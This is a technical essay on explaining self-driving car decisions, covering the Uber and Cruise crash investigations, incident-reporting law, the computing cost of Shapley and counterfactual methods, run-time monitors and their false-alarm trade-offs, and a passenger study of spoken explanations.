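Volvo ran a separate simulation of its own emergency braking, with 20 variations in how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Varying her movement is a useful way to allow for uncertainty about the scene, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

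The software's behaviour explains only part of the crash. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

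On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly six metres.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent's engineers went through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, using a program that displays the logs as pictures. They explained why the car hit the pedestrian and why it moved off afterwards.

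The second explanation is more convincing. Just before impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidars could detect little more than her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The collision detector used this tracking data to place her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered the milder response of pulling over into the outermost lane.

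The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled that lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the car's position as a place to stop. On this account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, just as removing either the lead car or its brake lights releases the brakes in the toy planner.

Exponent also ruled out unstable classification of the pedestrian as a cause of the decision to pull over. Unlike Uber's system, the software classified her correctly at first, but only intermittently after the other driver hit her. This didn't affect the decision because, after a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

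The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software interpreted as a malfunction. The software had not recognised that a woman was underneath. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, without the wheel discrepancy, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

### Choosing which decision to explain

The account of the first impact is more open to dispute. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before contact. According to the summary, however, a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the other driver hit her, 2.9 seconds before contact. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, since a request then would have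 come about two seconds earlier than necessary.

Koopman starts the analysis earlier, when the pedestrian walked across the Cruise car's own lane. She took 2.6 seconds to cross, and in that time the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Then, 4.8 seconds before contact, the paths it predicted for her and for the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked each path only against its own plan, never against the other path. A driver who noticed the danger in the next lane might have slowed down then.

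A report should state which moments in the logs the investigators examined and why they started there, because that choice can change what they find. If they ask only whether the car could have stopped after a woman fell in front of it, they will conclude that it had almost no time. If they also use the same logs to ask why the car kept accelerating next to a likely collision, they will find a weakness in the planner.

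The recall dealt with the second decision. According to NHTSA (2023), Cruise recalled 950 units to update collision detection software that could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA had also opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, which a better collision detector would not resolve.

Incomplete recordings can also hide the decision that needs explaining. The 14-second video that Cruise's staff relied on that night did not show the car pulling over. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had processed all the car's data. By then, Cruise had drafted a press statement saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

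### A recall that did not end the problem

More recently, Waymo recalled its software after cars entered closed freeway roadworks in the spring of 2026, yet three cars entered another closure in November.

At least two explanations fit these facts. The repair may have failed to fix the original weakness, or the November closure may have exposed a different one. Waymo could investigate this by replaying the November and spring logs on the repaired software, changing the cones, signs and lane markings one at a time. If a missing arrow board flips the decision in both sets, the repair did not fix the cause. If the car no longer enters the spring closures, and its entry into the November closure depends on the spacing of the cones, Waymo has found a second weakness.

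Running old logs on new software is the right test here, because the aim is to check whether the repair works. To explain the original entries, Waymo would still need the software version the cars were running in the spring.

### Where the logged outputs run out

In the Tempe and San Francisco accounts, investigators mainly read intermediate outputs that the software had already computed, such as "bicycle", "left lane" and "side collision". Engineers had designed these outputs as interfaces between components, so their meaning was known in advance, unlike that of the numbered features inside a network, which researchers have to infer. Neither account depends on heat maps, Shapley values or generated images.

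Priyadershi and colleagues' rubric favours causal models for investigating incidents, but neither investigation needed to learn a causal graph from data because the software's design documents already showed which output fed into which decision.

But logged outputs explain a decision only down to the component that produced them. The Tempe log records that the classification switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", but not what in the lidar data caused the switch. Similarly, Cruise's filing describes the car's predictor as a deep learning model. The log can show that the model predicted the pedestrian would clear the lane, but not which scene features led to that prediction.

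The research tools are better suited to the remaining questions. An investigator could compute an attribution for the "vehicle" score immediately before and after a switch, then delete the highlighted lidar points and rerun the classifier. If deleting the points from the bicycle's frame changes the classification, she has a cause she can test on other people pushing bicycles. Tracing the error further, to particular training clips, would take much more work.

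With an end-to-end model, these questions make up most of the investigation, because the log may contain only camera images and a planned trajectory, with no classification to show that the model misclassified a person as a vehicle. An investigator can still find where the decision flips and delete objects one at a time, since this requires only the inputs and the model. But if deleting a pedestrian leaves the trajectory unchanged, the test can't show whether the model failed to detect her or detected her and predicted that she would stay in the next lane, and these faults need different repairs.

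Some models produce extra outputs, such as detected objects or written reasons, which a company can log. An investigator should treat these as leads to test by replay.

All of this work depends on the company's cooperation. Uber supplied the data and the playback to the NTSB. The NTSB could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but it had no second source for the object classifications. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and interviews with its engineers, and the published version blacks out much of the detail about what the car detected. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the most important steps.

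### Legal duties after an incident

Omeiza (2022) discusses the Molly problem in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly while she is crossing a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Omeiza argues that a record of what the car observed and which rules and signs it acted on could give investigators clues, provided the explanations are comprehensive and faithful.

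The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, made a similar recommendation to the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. The laboratory said that automated decision-making systems should be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident", that their decisions should be explainable, and that companies should store the main data streams from before, during and after an accident. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze quote the recommendation from the commission's preliminary consultation paper, which they criticise for not setting out fuller requirements.

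Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It allows ministers to set rules on what information companies must collect and share, and makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information or give false information. It also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents and demand evidence, to find out how to reduce risk rather than to assign blame.

The Act therefore supports the recommendation on data access more than on explanation. It contains no general duty to explain why a car made a particular decision, and it leaves the details of recording to regulations. The government plans to launch the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

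US reporting rules also focus on what happened. At the time of the San Francisco crash, NHTSA required reports after one, ten and 30 days, with a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the pull-over and the dragging out of its first two reports and included them only in the 30-day report. A regulator can detect such an omission by comparing the report with a complete video, but also needs the logs, the map and the software version to check a company's explanation of why the car pulled over.

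## Why these tools do not carry over to real-time driving

An investigator can spend weeks on one braking decision because the recorded scene does not change. The scene around a moving car keeps changing while the computer generates an explanation, and Patapati and colleagues estimate that the car has to react within roughly 100 milliseconds to avoid a collision.

### Computing time

Suppose a planner takes 20 milliseconds per run, and an engineer wants exact Shapley values for ten features of the scene. The calculation needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, which take about 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time. If she fills in the missing features with values from 100 recorded scenes and averages the outputs, the calculation takes about 34 minutes.

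Batching reduces the total time because a graphics processor can run many inputs at once. If it handles 64 inputs in 80 milliseconds, the 1,024 runs take about 1.3 seconds. But the car's processor already runs the driving software, so these batches would compete with the planner for memory and time.

Sampling reduces the number of runs. The engineer adds the features in random orders and averages the change in output that each feature makes. Once she has the outputs for no features and for all ten, each order needs nine more runs, so 20 orders take 182 runs. In the toy planner, the lead car adds 0.3 or 0.7 to the score, depending on the order, so an average over 20 orders typically misses the true value of 0.5 by about 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.045. Halving that error takes about four times as many runs.

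The fastest option is to train a second network that predicts the Shapley values in a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) report in *FastSHAP* that this is orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute the values from scratch for every input. They tested it on tabular data and ordinary images, not on driving.

The table compares these options with OCTET's search for a counterfactual image. Zemni and colleagues timed that search in batches of 16, but the other times are illustrative.

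| Method | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, one run at a time | 20.5 s | 284 m |
| The same in batches of 64 | 1.3 s | 18 m |
| 20 random orders in batches of 64 | 0.24 s | 3.3 m |
| A network that predicts the values | 0.02 s | 0.3 m |
| OCTET's counterfactual search | 28 s | 389 m |

Even without the reconstruction step, OCTET would need about four seconds, during which the car would travel 58 metres. If the 28-second figure is the time for a whole batch divided by the number of images, the first result appears only after seven and a half minutes.

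Scene edits and exact Shapley values therefore take too long to compute during driving, but not every attribution method does. A gradient heat map needs only one backward pass through the network, so it may well be fast enough.

### Too late to use

The planner has to make a decision before anything can explain it, so a faster computer would shorten the delay but not remove it. A planner that computes a new trajectory ten times a second makes about 200 more decisions during an explanation that takes 20 seconds to produce. In the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, so an explanation of the first classification would have described one that the software had already dropped.

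Handing control from the car to a human driver takes even longer, usually a few seconds according to Atakishiyev and colleagues. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres in three seconds. The driver also has to understand the explanation, and Omeiza doubts that a heat map would prompt an immediate response from a driver or passenger. A robotaxi may have nobody behind the wheel to take over.

The car's software can't act on an explanation without further instructions. Suppose an attribution method assigns a parked car 40% of the credit for a decision to brake. Someone has to decide in advance whether that share is acceptable and what the car should do if it isn't. That amounts to designing a run-time monitor, which can often use a simpler signal than a Shapley value.

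### New scenes and new software

Analysing the planner offline and applying the findings on the road avoids the delay, but only while the planner behaves as it did in the analysis. For example, an engineer may find on dry roads that a detector misses pale lorries when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. On wet tarmac, reflected glare may cause the same failure with the sun at 15 degrees.

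A software update can also change the planner's behaviour without any change in the scene. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that training can give different results even on the same data. Patapati and colleagues write that explanations can lag behind an update and mislead people. If a company retrains the planner but leaves the old FastSHAP network in the car, the network's explanations will still describe the old planner, and its output will not show the mismatch.

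The work an update causes depends on what the monitor measures. If it compares the network's activations with stored ones, the company has to record the stored activations again, because the same activation can represent something else after retraining. A monitor that calculates the sun's position still works, but its threshold may be wrong. The car may slow down needlessly because retraining has fixed the weakness, or too late because the weakness now begins when the sun is higher. The company should therefore tie each threshold to a software version and rerun the tests behind it before every release.

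### Who checks the explainer

An engineer working offline can tolerate a tool that is sometimes wrong because she can check its output. She can delete the highlighted object, undo part of an edit or repeat a search in a second simulator. There is no time for these checks while a car is driving. If the car's behaviour depends on an explanation, the tool that produces it becomes a safety component and needs its own requirements, tests and known failure rate.

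The explainer may also share the planner's weaknesses. When the detector misses the white lorry, an attribution over the detected objects would leave the lorry out and divide the credit for "keep going" among the lane markings and the vehicles in other lanes. The attribution could accurately describe the planner's decision and still give no warning.

An explainer that shares a processor with the planner can create a hazard. If it takes too long on a crowded street, the next trajectory may arrive late. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey of run-time checks on neural networks, describes a similar problem with a monitor that tests whether detected objects behave consistently between images. The monitor's performance falls rapidly as the number of objects in a frame increases.

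### Signals from the same pass

Some readings, such as CW-Net's concept values, take almost no extra computation because the network has already done most of it. Kenny and colleagues found that values above 0.5 for "approaching stopped vehicle" coincided with slowing. A monitor could catch phantom obstacles by raising a flag whenever this value exceeds 0.5 and the perception system has found no stopped vehicle.

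Many of the flags would be wrong, since the classifier's precision was only 23 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, was 0.31. If both figures are averages of the same kind, the classifier also missed about half of the cases in which a concept applied.

Novelty monitors don't need named concepts. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that records which units near the network's output are active for each training image the network classified correctly. During driving, the monitor looks up the current pattern and treats the decision as less reliable if the pattern is new. Choosing how closely patterns must match is difficult. Forty units that are either on or off have about a trillion possible patterns, so requiring an exact match would flag many ordinary scenes, while a loose match would accept almost anything. Developers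 can also take frequent new patterns as a sign that the roads no longer resemble the training data and that the network may need an update.

The network's own probabilities are a weaker signal. A classifier normally uses the softmax function to convert its scores into probabilities, but according to the survey, these can be overconfident on unfamiliar data. If the network gives "sky" a probability of 0.98 where the white trailer stands, a monitor that flags uncertain predictions will not flag this one.

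Another approach also edits the scene but fixes the edit in advance, so it needs no search. If an engineer mirrors a camera image, for instance, a lane-keeping network should steer by about the same angle in the opposite direction. *MarMot* (2023) uses such relations, called metamorphic relations, to monitor a driving system. Each one can require an extra run of the network. The evaluation covers execution overhead, the time left to react, and false alarms in odd scenes that cause no misbehaviour. It used a simulated car and a small rover on two circuits, and the paper acknowledges that the rover is far from a real self-driving car.

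*Drive the Thoughts* develops a further check for vision-language-action models, which tests whether the planned trajectory matches the manoeuvre in the model's written reasoning. This can catch a plan to leave the lane when the reasoning is "keep lane". But if the model fails to detect the lorry, generates reasoning that the lane is clear and plans to drive on, the check passes because the two outputs agree.

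### Turning an offline rule into a monitor

To convert the offline rule into the low-sun monitor in the safety-case example, the engineer dropped one condition, the pale vehicle ahead, because the car can't detect it. The two remaining conditions are that the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 15 degrees of the direction of travel.

Next she widens the thresholds, perhaps from 10 and 15 degrees to 12 and 20, because the original limits come from a finite set of runs. She also has to prevent the monitor from switching on and off as the road bends, for example by keeping it active until the sun has been outside the range for ten seconds.

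Then she chooses the response. Suppose further tests show that under a low sun, the detector finds pale vehicles at 25 metres instead of 60. With the braking assumed earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs 20.7 metres to stop, so a limit of 50 leaves about four metres to spare. At 60 km/h, the stopping distance is

16.7 × 0.5 + 16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres,

which is too long. The 25 metres would itself need checking at different sun angles and on wet roads, because the whole calculation depends on it.

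Finally, she tests the car with the monitor in closed loop and logs every activation on the road. If the car fails to detect a pale vehicle while the monitor is inactive, the rule does not cover the whole problem.

Some rules cannot be reduced to two angles. The survey describes a way to learn a monitor from simulations, using a formal specification of what counts as a problem. The specification can refer to events that the monitored component cannot observe, such as the presence of the undetected lorry, and the monitor learns which observable signals accompany them.

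### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection leaves the car no safer than it would be without the monitor, and less safe if the company relaxed another safeguard because of the monitor. False alarms are also a problem, and they can be very frequent because the monitor makes so many checks. At ten checks per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces an alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) reports that a novelty monitor that had worked on well-prepared datasets could produce many false alarms on a laboratory race track, and calls a rate such as 1 per cent inappropriate for driving.

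Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms. If the checks were independent, the rate would fall to one in a million, or about one every 28 hours. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a harmless shadow that triggers the first alarm will probably trigger the next two. Waiting also delays a correct alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 4.4 metres.

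Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores 100,000 approaches to junctions, 100 of which are hazardous.

| Alarm when score exceeds | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 36 false alarms for each additional hazard caught. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 900 for each. That may still be worthwhile if the car responds by slowing gently. But if it brakes hard, and one needless stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, the second change would cause 18 collisions to catch ten more hazards. An engineer therefore has to choose the response before setting the threshold, and might well use a low threshold for slowing gently and a high one for emergency braking.

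### Live explanations for drivers and passengers

The evidence on safety drivers comes mainly from CW-Net. In the cyclist test, the driver's caution grew over repeated runs. MIT News likewise reports that a driver who has learned of the planner's mistake can slow down or take over sooner in similar situations. The explanation helped on the next approach to a cyclist, and the driver did not have to read and act on it within a fraction of a second.

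According to The Rundown AI, CW-Net's project page describes the system as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must avoid distracting them. It is not known whether such a display prevents crashes.

Distraction by a car's own screen can be fatal. In a Texas crash involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, the driver was searching for navigation on the infotainment screen, according to MIT CTL's *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). An explanation panel of changing probabilities would compete for the same attention, though the screen in that crash was not showing one.

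Passengers have different needs. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each took three automated rides of about four minutes, in varying order, and heard spoken explanations such as "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". One ride used vague wording, calling anything from a bicycle to a van a "vehicle", which hid any perception errors. The other two used specific wording that exposed either a few errors or many. The errors never affected the driving.

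The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, along with how often people pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Explanations | Wrong | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

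Hearing many errors made people significantly more anxious than either of the other rides. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but its results don't support this, because the ratings for the vague ride and the specific ride with few errors were almost identical and did not differ significantly.

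All three rides were equally safe in that the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions, so the passengers' feelings depended on the explanations and not the driving. This creates a conflict for designers, because vague wording spares passengers needless worry when the software labels a van as a bus, but it would also hide the error when the software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, which a safety driver or engineer may need to know about.

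The study provides little evidence about whether a live explainer would work. Omeiza and colleagues edited the explanations beforehand and adjusted their timing, and the passengers could not take control. The study therefore measured reactions to well-timed speech, without the delays a real system would add.

### Explanations built into the model

Some developers argue that the delay disappears if the model produces its explanation while it decides. Tomov stresses that the planner uses CW-Net's concepts to choose a trajectory, so they are not "educated guesses generated after the fact". Patapati and colleagues argue similarly for a driving model that outputs steering, speed and a short written reason in the same forward pass.

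The argument about delay is right for concept values, because the planner has to compute them anyway and a display or monitor can receive them as soon as the trajectory is ready. It is weaker for written reasons, because every token takes time. At 20 milliseconds per token, a reason of 20 tokens takes 0.4 seconds, and the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. A model can send the trajectory first and write afterwards, but then the reason arrives late again. If the trajectory has to wait for the text, the decision slows down, as it did in the nuReasoning experiment. Patapati and colleagues describe their model as real-time but report no measured latency.

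Producing a concept value or written reason quickly also doesn't make it correct, and both systems rely on something else in an emergency. Patapati and colleagues add a separate collision predictor that overrides the model when contact is likely, and in the CW-Net cyclist test a rule-based backup stopped the car. Drive the Thoughts lists other checks, including fixed limits on speed and distance, and a monitor that compares the planned path with the predicted movement of other road users and hands control to a fallback. These checks can stop the car without explaining the planner's decision.

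Built-in readings are more useful as a record. At the moment of each decision, a company can log every concept value from the software version that is driving, along with the trajectory it influenced. An engineer who later investigates a stop can then start by changing those values in a replay, without having to reconstruct them first.
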